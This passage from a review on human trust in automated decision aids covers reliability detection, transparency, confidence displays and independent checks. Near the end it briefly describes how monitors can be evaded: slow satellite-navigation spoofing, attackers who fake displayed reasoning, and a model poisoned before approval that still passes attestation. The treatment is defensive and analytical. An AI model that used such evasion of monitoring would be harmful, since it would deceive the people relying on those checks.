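The slider may also have influenced which model fitted the students' ratings best. It returned to 50% before every rating, so the students had to move it each time. In earlier research that favoured the stepwise model, the slider stayed at the person's last answer, which made it easier to leave a slightly outdated estimate unchanged. The students also had no other task and saw at most 160 cases. People with other tasks might stop updating their estimates when they are busy, and experienced operators might need stronger evidence before changing theirs.

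### Without feedback

The students learned the right answer after every case. Many real users don't, and can only compare the aid's advice with their own judgement. If their errors are independent of the aid's and there are two possible answers, the two will agree in a proportion of cases equal to

0.5 + 2 × (h − 0.5) × (a − 0.5)

where h is the person's accuracy and a is the aid's. For a person who is right 60% of the time, a drop in the aid's reliability from 90% to 50% lowers agreement only from 58% to 50%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the same drop lowers it from 82% to 50%. So the people who most need an aid are the least able to notice that it has got worse.

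In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested 98 people without giving them feedback. Participants judged whether images of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was always 51 to 49, and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. An aid gave its recommendation beforehand. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six steps over 300 images for one group, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between sets of images, but not in which direction.

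Trust declined both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid improved from 50%. In a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain once people have used an unreliable aid, and recommend that people start using an aid only when it is reliable enough.

The recommendation is sensible, but the participants may not have been biased against the aid. The task was difficult and they received no feedback, so they might hardly have been able to see the aid improve. Someone who began with high trust and found that the aid agreed with them little more than half the time had reason to trust it less, even as it was getting better. In the experiment, reliability also influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own judgement, as one would expect if they were using that judgement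 to check the aid.

### How large a loss people notice

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026), Tan, Xu and colleagues examined when people decide that an aid has become less reliable, which an estimate on a slider doesn't show. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned what was normal for the aid, usually over 60 cases. They then checked its outputs for another 100 cases and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had dropped permanently. The actual drop was 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants weren't told about it.

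Tan, Xu and Ma first reported the experiment in the *International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics*. They studied when people noticed a drop in the aid's reliability and whether they were right. People reported larger drops earlier and more accurately. When the aid started at 90% reliability, they took longer to report a drop but made fewer mistakes.

The reanalysis estimated how far reliability had to fall for a person to have an even chance of reporting the drop within a given number of cases. For 100 cases, the required drop was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 for the one that started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance.

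It would be easy to conclude that people are better at noticing a decline in a mediocre aid. But the fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant pressed the button when nothing had changed:

| Loss of reliability | Reported within 100 cases, 75% baseline | Reported within 100 cases, 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

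People using the 75% reliable aid reported a 5-point loss more often than people using the 90% reliable aid, but they also gave more than three times as many false reports. Their lower threshold therefore partly reflects a greater readiness to press the button. Treating each report as a "yes" in a signal detection task gives a d′ for a 5-point loss of about 1.0 with the 75% aid and 1.5 with the 90% aid. By this rough measure, people were better at detecting a decline in the more reliable aid.

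Statistically, a 5-point drop in reliability should be easier to notice in an aid that starts at 90% than in one that starts at 75%. The drop raises the average number of errors in 100 cases from 10 to 15 for the 90% aid and from 25 to 30 for the 75% aid. Chance variation is larger when errors are common, so five extra errors are about 1.7 standard deviations above the original average for the 90% aid but only 1.2 for the 75% aid.

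Most of the apparent improvement over time in noticing lost reliability seems to come from people making more reports of any kind, including false ones. The loss needed for an even chance of a report fell from 10.1 points after 40 cases to 2.5 after 100 with the 75% baseline, and from 9.7 to 4.6 with the 90% baseline. (The estimates for the first 20 cases, 18.2 and 15.7 points, are well outside the range tested.) People gather more evidence as they see more cases, but they also get more chances to press the button, and the analysis counted a report as permanent. With no loss and a 75% baseline, the model's rate of false reports rises from 2% after 20 cases to 14% after 60 and 31% after 100. The effect of each additional point of lost reliability didn't change significantly over that time.

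Participants also differed greatly in how readily they reported a loss of reliability. With the 75% baseline and no loss of reliability, the model implies a false-report rate of about 75% for someone one standard deviation readier to report than average, and about 6% for someone one standard deviation less ready. If a manager relied on a single operator, the reports would therefore reflect that person's readiness to report as much as the aid's reliability.

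Outside the laboratory, false reports would probably matter more, because most aids aren't deteriorating at any given time. Suppose reliability drops by 5 points in one of every 20 periods, each 100 cases long, and stays the same in the others. At the rates in the table, about 25% of reports would be correct with the 90% baseline and 10% with the 75% baseline.

The experiment also made detection easier than it often is in practice. Participants had just learned how the aid normally performed, knew that it might get worse, and had been told to watch for this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work in which people who had other tasks monitored automation least well when its reliability was high and constant. When monitoring was their only task, the automation's reliability made no difference to how well they did it. A busy operator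 could therefore easily miss the decline of an aid that has worked steadily for months.

The reanalysis also combined scenarios in which the aid's errors were false alarms with scenarios in which they were misses. Averaging the two may hide a difference, because people overlook misses much more often than false alarms.

### The belief that automation is either perfect or broken

Some people may react strongly to an error because of what they think it means. Researchers call the tendency to see automation as infallible a "perfect automation schema", and people who have it lose more trust when an aid errs. Merritt and colleagues describe a questionnaire that measures two parts of this tendency. The first is high expectations, measured with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The second is all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation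 either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, measured with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

High expectations of an aid and all-or-none thinking about its errors were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after errors. This complicates the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that people underestimate imperfect aids because they expect them to be flawless. A person can expect a great deal from an aid and still accept an occasional error. The larger problem seems to be that people infer a lasting fault from one error.

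Concluding from one error that an aid has broken would lead to more mistakes if the aid was still good. A 95% reliable aid has a 64% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 cases. A user who then abandoned it and worked alone at 80% accuracy would make 15 more errors in every 100 cases than if they had kept following it. If the aid had broken, the same conclusion would help, because the user would be among the first to stop following it.

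An experiment on loan decisions raises doubts about how common the schema is. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* compared advice that supposedly came from a person, an AI or a conventional decision support system. Average trust was 85 out of 100 for the person, 78 for the support system and 76 for the AI. If people expected automation to be perfect, they should have trusted the person least.

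After seeing a failure, participants followed the advice less closely and rated its reliability at 83% on average, compared with 86% among those who had received only correct advice. The second group had seen no errors, so disappointed expectations can't explain why their rating was well below 100%. They may reasonably have assumed that an adviser with a perfect record so far would eventually make a mistake.

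These ratings also show why it helps to separate sensitivity from calibration in people's estimates of an aid's reliability, as *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) does. The study varies how long people have used the aid and how noticeable its errors are. Sensitivity here means that estimates rise and fall with the aid's reliability, not d′, and calibration means that they match it. Someone who rates a 90% reliable aid at 75% and a 70% reliable one at 55% is sensitive but badly calibrated. They would notice that an aid had become worse, but might already be ignoring it.

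Errors that are hard to notice could distort estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose a user overlooks 20% of false alarms and 50% of misses. An aid that errs in ten of 100 cases will seem 92% reliable to this user if all its errors are false alarms, and 95% reliable if they are all misses. If its errors gradually shifted from false alarms to misses, it would seem to improve even though its reliability had not changed.

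### Errors that participants cannot predict

In the ship experiments, the aid's errors were random and unrelated to the ships, so a student could learn how often it failed but not when it was likely to fail. One of the researchers behind these experiments has criticised the use of random errors, including in his own work. During the dispute over automation failures, he wrote that participants in most studies see a fixed number of randomly placed errors, so all they can learn about an aid's reliability is how often it errs. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on the situation, and experienced people could predict when they would need to step in.

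When a fault affects an aid only in certain conditions, users who count errors in those conditions separately can detect it more often and with far fewer false alarms. Suppose an aid is 95% reliable day and night until a fault lowers its reliability at night to 45%. If a fifth of cases occur at night, overall reliability falls to 85%. A user who counts all errors and becomes suspicious at five in 50 cases would detect the fault 89% of the time and wrongly suspect a healthy aid 10% of the time. About ten of those 50 cases occur at night. A user who counts only errors at night and becomes suspicious at three would detect the fault 97% of the time and wrongly suspect a healthy aid about 1% of the time. This user could also keep following the aid by day. If the errors were unrelated to the time of day, counting only night cases would just leave the user with less evidence.

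Users have to know which condition to watch. If they compare errors by day and night, in rain and sun, and across every kind of ship, they will eventually find a cluster that is due to chance.

Strickland and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their models and give the example of a doctor who knows that an algorithm performs poorly for patients with particular symptoms. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues on "error boundaries", the combinations of features for which an aid tends to fail. How well people worked with an aid depended on how simple its boundary was and whether it failed always or only sometimes inside the boundary. A model of how people learn an aid's overall reliability might also describe how they learn its reliability within such a boundary, but the ship experiments couldn't test this.

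Another problem is that most experiments include many failures in one session. According to the same critic, people often miss the first failure and get better at detecting later ones, so results from an experiment with dozens of errors may not apply well to an operator who encounters one in a year. Tan and colleagues' participants, for instance, could practise looking for a decline over 12 scenarios.

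Driving research has a related gap. Kanaan and Donmez found only two studies with a systemic failure, the category that includes a sensor impaired by weather. They suggest this may be because researchers have to guess how new driving systems will fail, realistic failures take more resources to simulate, and some research questions don't require them. Researchers may also reuse familiar scenarios because it is convenient. As a result, few participants in driving studies have had the chance to learn that a car's automation gets worse in fog.

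## Warning people when and why an aid may be wrong

Users learn an aid's weaknesses slowly if they learn them only from its errors, and some of those errors do harm. Designers can instead show how the aid reached its advice, display its confidence level, or tell users the conditions in which it performs badly. They can also give users a second source of information to check the advice against. Each remedy reveals some sources of error better than others.

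### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Transparency means showing the user what an aid took into account and how it reached its advice. Gegoff and colleagues tested its effects in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In 120 missions, 193 people chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differed in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the importance of each varied between missions. A map showed four environmental factors, such as thunderstorms, which mattered only if they lay on a vehicle's route. An aid called the Recommender took all this into account and proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

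The Recommender erred by leaving out a relevant factor or miscalculating its effect. For example, it might add 10 minutes to a journey for a storm that would cause a 14-minute delay. Participants had a minute to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Everyone saw bar charts of its calculated scores. People in the high-transparency groups also saw a symbol for each factor it had included and the amount it had added or subtracted. They could therefore spot an omitted storm by comparing the chart with the map.

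The Recommender was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the others. With less detail, people with the 65% reliable aid correctly used good advice less often than people with the 90% reliable one, but this difference was no longer significant with more detail. Across both aids, the extra detail raised correct use of good advice from 88% to 94% and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds.

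Additional detail did not help people reject the better aid's wrong recommendations. The high-transparency group rejected 65% of them, and the group given less detail rejected 67%. With the weaker aid, the high-transparency group rejected 76% of wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the details less closely when the aid was usually right. But they did not record where people looked, and some participants may have studied the details without understanding them.

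The evidence about misuse is weaker than the evidence about disuse. The drop from 76% to 65% comes from a single planned comparison (p = 0.02, apparently one-sided). The overall analysis found no significant effect of reliability, transparency or their combination on how often people rejected wrong advice. The better aid gave inaccurate information in only 12 missions, so each participant had at most 12 chances to reject a bad plan. The researchers also told participants whether their aid was "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", so the difference might partly reflect those descriptions.

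In the measure of disuse, a participant who chose the right plan but misjudged the accuracy of the information did not count as having used the advice correctly. Some of the benefit of transparency may therefore have come from participants spotting harmless errors, not from accepting more good advice.

Later experiments with the same task avoid this problem by scoring only the choice of plan. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments. On average, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and trusted the aid more, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

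Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people would study the details more carefully if they had asked for them. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, an 80% reliable aid sometimes let them choose how much to see. The students opened the details in 41% of missions, although the details appeared without delay, and a fifth of the students never opened them. They were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they always or never saw the details.

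In the first experiment, students opened the details mostly in missions they considered difficult, rating those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty and the rest 3.9. The size of the financial penalty for a mistake made little difference, and they opened the details in 40% of missions with a larger penalty and 37% of those with a smaller one. Difficulty is an unreliable guide to when an aid needs checking, because an aid that doesn't account for a relevant fact can be wrong about a case that looks easy. A user who opens the details only in hard cases will not see the omission in such cases.

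Designers can also explain an aid's reasoning before anyone uses it. An earlier version of Caskade, the ship-steering aid, ignored the rule that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel. Pharmer and colleagues added this rule to the algorithm and told their 72 students that it was now included. When Caskade correctly recommended a left turn, against the rule, the students followed the recommendation 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier experiment. Students who knew that the algorithm took the rule into account could infer that there was a good reason for the exception.

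The students also accepted wrong advice less often than those in the earlier experiment (68% of the time compared with 85%), although each received only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues had changed the algorithm as well as the instructions, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference. Their paper also contradicts itself about safety. The discussion of the experiment reports that the ships passed at safer distances than before, but the general discussion reports no improvement.

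Transparency is best at revealing missing context, but only to a user who knows the missing fact. In the vehicle task, the omitted storm was always on the map. But a doctor who doesn't know that a patient has stopped taking a drug won't notice anything wrong when the display lists that drug among the aid's reasons.

Showing an aid's inputs does less to expose a bad sensor, because users can't recognize a false altitude without another reading to compare it with. Showing the inputs might expose tampering if an attacker has altered only those inputs and the user knows the true values, but an attacker who controls the display can show convincing reasons for the wrong advice.

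### Displaying the aid's confidence

Confidence information is an aid's estimate of how likely its current advice is to be correct. It should help users decide which advice to check. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested it on 131 students with a 75% reliable version of the vehicle task. About half the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each plan, and knew that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being correct. The labels were accurate, and each appeared in half the missions.

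Students who saw the labels did no better overall. They accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, and students without labels accepted 88% and rejected 73%. Yet they did use the labels:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender's advice was correct | 60% | 90% |
| Students accepted correct advice | 87% | 91% |
| Students rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |
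| Students' accuracy, calculated from these figures | 82% | 88% |

When the Recommender's confidence was lower, students were more willing to reject its advice, whether it was right or wrong. They also took longer to decide and found the work harder. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, even when they saw more of the Recommender's reasoning. Seeing more of the reasoning again led students to accept more correct advice, but not to reject more wrong advice.

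The labels could have improved accuracy only slightly. During practice missions without the Recommender, the students who would later see the labels were right 82% of the time. If they had always followed highly confident advice and ignored the rest, they would have been right in about 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 86% of missions. They were right in about 85%, compared with about 84% for students without labels.

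McGuirl and Sarter had obtained a better result in 2006 with pilots making decisions about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues point to an important difference between the experiments. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, much like the Recommender, but only 25% of the time when its confidence was low.

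Some pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. To see why this could work for them but not for the students, suppose that there are two possible answers and that high and low confidence are equally common. Following high-confidence advice and doing the opposite of low-confidence advice would give these results:

| | Always follow the aid | Do the opposite when confidence is low |
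|---|---|---|
| Pilots' aid (89% and 25% correct) | 57% | 82% |
| Students' aid (90% and 60% correct) | 75% | 65% |

The same strategy gains 25 percentage points with the pilots' aid but loses 10 with the students'. It still led the pilots to reject the quarter of low-confidence advice that was correct.

This difference probably explains much of the contrast, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The pilots were experts and presumably had to fly an aircraft while they considered the advice, whereas the students had only one task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that alarms with several levels of certainty have helped people who had another task. A signal about which advice to check is more useful to someone who has no time to check all of it. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies both the accuracy of low-confidence advice and the number of tasks.

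A second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, with 56 students, shows another way for confidence information to fail. Half the students saw a percentage next to each of Caskade's recommendations:

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence displayed | Caskade's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

The displayed percentages were in the right order, but they differed by at most 15 percentage points, while the actual accuracies differed by 41. Students who saw the percentages followed 75% of the recommendations and students who didn't followed 72%, not a significant difference. Those who saw them also accepted slightly more of the wrong advice (61% compared with 51%), although this could be due to chance. Across both groups, students followed Caskade less often on harder problems. Some had probably worked out from the feedback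 or the ships' positions what the percentages were meant to show.

### Telling people where the aid is weaker

Confidence information requires the aid to judge each case correctly. Designers can avoid this requirement by telling users in advance how the aid's reliability depends on conditions (researchers call this context-related reliability). A user who knows that an aid is 95% reliable by day and 45% reliable at night can stop following it on the first night, without waiting for it to err. If the user can tell that it is dark, the warning works even when the aid can't detect darkness.

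Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied how telling operators when and why an aid may be wrong affects where they look and whether they notice failures. Later papers cite their work for different conclusions. One review cites it as evidence that operators become complacent more easily when nobody explains an aid's behaviour. Another paper lists it among studies in which people used aids inappropriately even after learning how likely the aids were to be right. Bagheri and Jamieson published two related papers that year, so the two accounts may refer to different experiments. Both accounts could also be correct, because an explanation can improve people's monitoring and still leave it far from ideal.

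An experiment with a robot that searched for target objects gives clearer support. Some people received only minimal information about the robot. Others learned how reliable it was and what affected its reliability, and they relied on it more appropriately, depending on it more when it performed well and less when it performed poorly. The informed group received both kinds of information, so the experiment didn't separate their effects.

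Knowing only how often an aid is right seems to help less. In a study by Schuler, people who received such figures adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn from feedback after each trial. The figures might help more outside the laboratory, where many users get no such feedback. But users can't tell from an overall figure which advice to doubt. The explanation in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments didn't help people do this either, and it made them trust the aid whether or not that trust was warranted. With a warning that the aid may be wrong at night or in fog, users know when to doubt it, so the warning can reduce misuse without causing disuse by day.

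Designers first have to measure how reliable the aid is in each condition, which is hard if the condition is rare. If an aid is right in 59% of 30 foggy test cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. A user who is right 70% of the time alone could not tell from this whether to follow the aid in fog. With 300 foggy cases, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 65%, so the user would know that the aid is less reliable in fog than they are alone. But a test of 1,000 cases, 3% of them foggy, would include only 30 foggy cases.

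A warning that lists the conditions in which an aid may be wrong suits sensors that fail in weather users can see and algorithms that leave out something the designers know about, such as road closures. Designers can't warn of an omission they haven't noticed. They also can't list conditions for tampering, because it has no fixed ones, and an attacker who reads the warning can strike when users have no reason to be suspicious.

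### Adding an independent check

A second source can expose an error even if no one knows its cause. A 2025 experiment with 192 people in a simulated air traffic control task tested whether a simple aid could expose the errors of a more automated one. The simple aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, and left the person to deal with them. The more automated aid resolved conflicts by itself.

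*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes two such aids. One highlights every pair of aircraft flying towards each other's paths at the same altitude, whether or not they would conflict. The other tells one aircraft in a conflicting pair to climb 1,000 feet. If a person has both aids and the second misses a conflict, the two aircraft stay at the same altitude and remain highlighted, so the person can see that something needs attention.

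In the experiment with 192 people, each person experienced a single failure. The table compares how many people missed it:

| Aids available | What failed | People who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolver only | Resolver | Baseline |
| Resolver and highlighting | Resolver | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Resolver and highlighting | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

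When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But when both aids failed, people did worse than if they had never had the highlighting. They had apparently come to treat an aircraft without a highlight as safe.

Whether the simple aid is worth adding therefore depends on how often it fails when the resolver does. If it also fails in a proportion s of the resolver's failures, it reduces misses as long as 8 × (1 − s) is greater than 15 × s, which means s must be below about 35%. This threshold is very rough, because the 8-point benefit would amount to only about four people if the four groups were equal in size.

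Users also have to notice an independent check for it to help. In Schuler's analysis of earlier experiments, the more reliable an aid was, the less often people verified its output. If users must choose to run a check, they are therefore most likely to skip it with a highly reliable aid, whose rare errors they least expect. The highlighting avoided this problem because it appeared automatically.

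Duplicating a sensor is a less effective check when a single cause can disable both copies. Suppose each of two identical airspeed probes fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. But if a tenth of each probe's failures have a cause that disables both, such as ice crystals, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

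Adding a third identical probe would hardly help, because the ice could block all three, as it probably did on Air France flight 447. If two blocked probes agreed with each other, a computer that uses the majority reading could even reject the correct reading from the third. Identical sensors also share any design flaw, and they can all err together if one technician makes the same mistake installing each one.

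A second sensor that works on a different principle is less likely to fail at the same time as the first. Satellite-derived ground speed and a wind forecast, for example, give an estimate of an aircraft's airspeed. This estimate is less accurate than a working probe, but ice in the probes doesn't affect it. A rough independent estimate may be a better check than a precise duplicate sensor, because the check only has to reveal large errors.

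A person or AI system that checks an aid can make the same error as the aid. One altered scan can mislead both a radiologist and an AI, and two AI models trained on the same examples may have learned the same misleading cue. Phoning the ward would be a better check.

### What an aid can report about itself

The source of an error affects, but doesn't fully determine, whether an aid can warn of it. A noisy sensor can often report its own state, an algorithm can't report a variable it never receives, and a compromised system may report falsely. But users can't simply expect warnings about noise and look out for the other two problems themselves.

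The argument is right about many cases, but each part has exceptions. A warning depends on the fault leaving a trace in data it has not corrupted, and on something checking those data.

Noise can usually be detected from the readings themselves, because it makes them scatter. Suppose a monitor takes ten readings of something that isn't changing, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the designers accept a false warning 5% of the time, the monitor will detect a doubling of the noise about 90% of the time. It will not detect a bias, which shifts all the readings without changing their scatter, or a sensor stuck at one value, whose readings don't scatter at all.

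A monitor may also fail to detect a problem, as with the false data on Qantas flight 72 and the poor visibility that Tesla's warning system missed. A noisy or obscured sensor can often report its state, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the sensor is working.

An algorithm calculates both its advice and its confidence from its inputs. If two cases differ only in a fact that it doesn't receive, it must give the same advice with the same confidence in both. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information can mislead when automation lacks certain information.

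The displayed confidence can still be correct on average. The ambulance aid was right 94.6% of the time, so displaying 94.6% in every case would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would not help a controller tell which routes a closure affected.

An aid can sometimes detect a missing fact through its effects on the facts it does receive. Unusual-input detection compares each new case with the cases used to build or test the aid. For example, the weight-based dose formula that works only for adults never receives the patient's age, but the software could refuse to give a dose for a weight of 4 kilograms because it is far outside the adult range. This check would miss a child who weighs 50 kilograms. It would also miss a patient who had stopped taking a listed drug, because the record would look ordinary.

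An aid can also be right in unusual cases. Suppose the ambulance aid warns of unusual traffic in half the cases where a closure matters and in 5% of the others. Closures matter in 5% of cases, so 10,000 cases produce 250 correct warnings and 475 false ones. Only about a third of the warnings are correct, and they don't identify the closed road. A radio call would therefore be a better response to a warning than immediately choosing another route.

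An aid can also look for missing facts by comparing its past predictions with what happened. If ambulances from one district repeatedly arrive later than predicted, that suggests a problem there. This method detects only errors that leave a record, and only after they have happened. An aid can also ask its user. Medication records are often wrong, so an AI assistant can ask a doctor whether the patient still takes every drug on the list, even when nothing suggests an error.

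Tampering may leave a trace too, if the attacker hasn't altered everything that could reveal it. Satellite navigation receivers check whether the available signals are consistent, which is a form of integrity monitoring. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. A fifth lets it check whether all the signals fit a single position, and a sixth can help it identify a satellite that doesn't fit. This exposes one false signal among several good ones, whether a fault or an attacker caused it, but not a spoofer who replaces all the signals with a consistent set.

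A monitor can also compare the position calculated from radio signals with motion sensors inside the aircraft, whose readings a radio transmitter can't alter. But the sensors' errors grow with time. If the position they give can drift by a mile in an hour, the monitor has to tolerate that much disagreement. It would easily detect a sudden jump of ten miles, but a spoofer who moves the false position by less than a mile an hour could avoid a warning.

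To detect altered software, a separate security chip can record a digital fingerprint of the program as it starts and send it, with a signature, to a second computer, which compares it with the fingerprint of a clean copy. This check works even if the aid's own software gives a false report, as long as the attacker hasn't also compromised the chip or the second computer. A match shows that the program is the approved one, but not that its inputs are true. A model that was poisoned before its makers approved it will also match.
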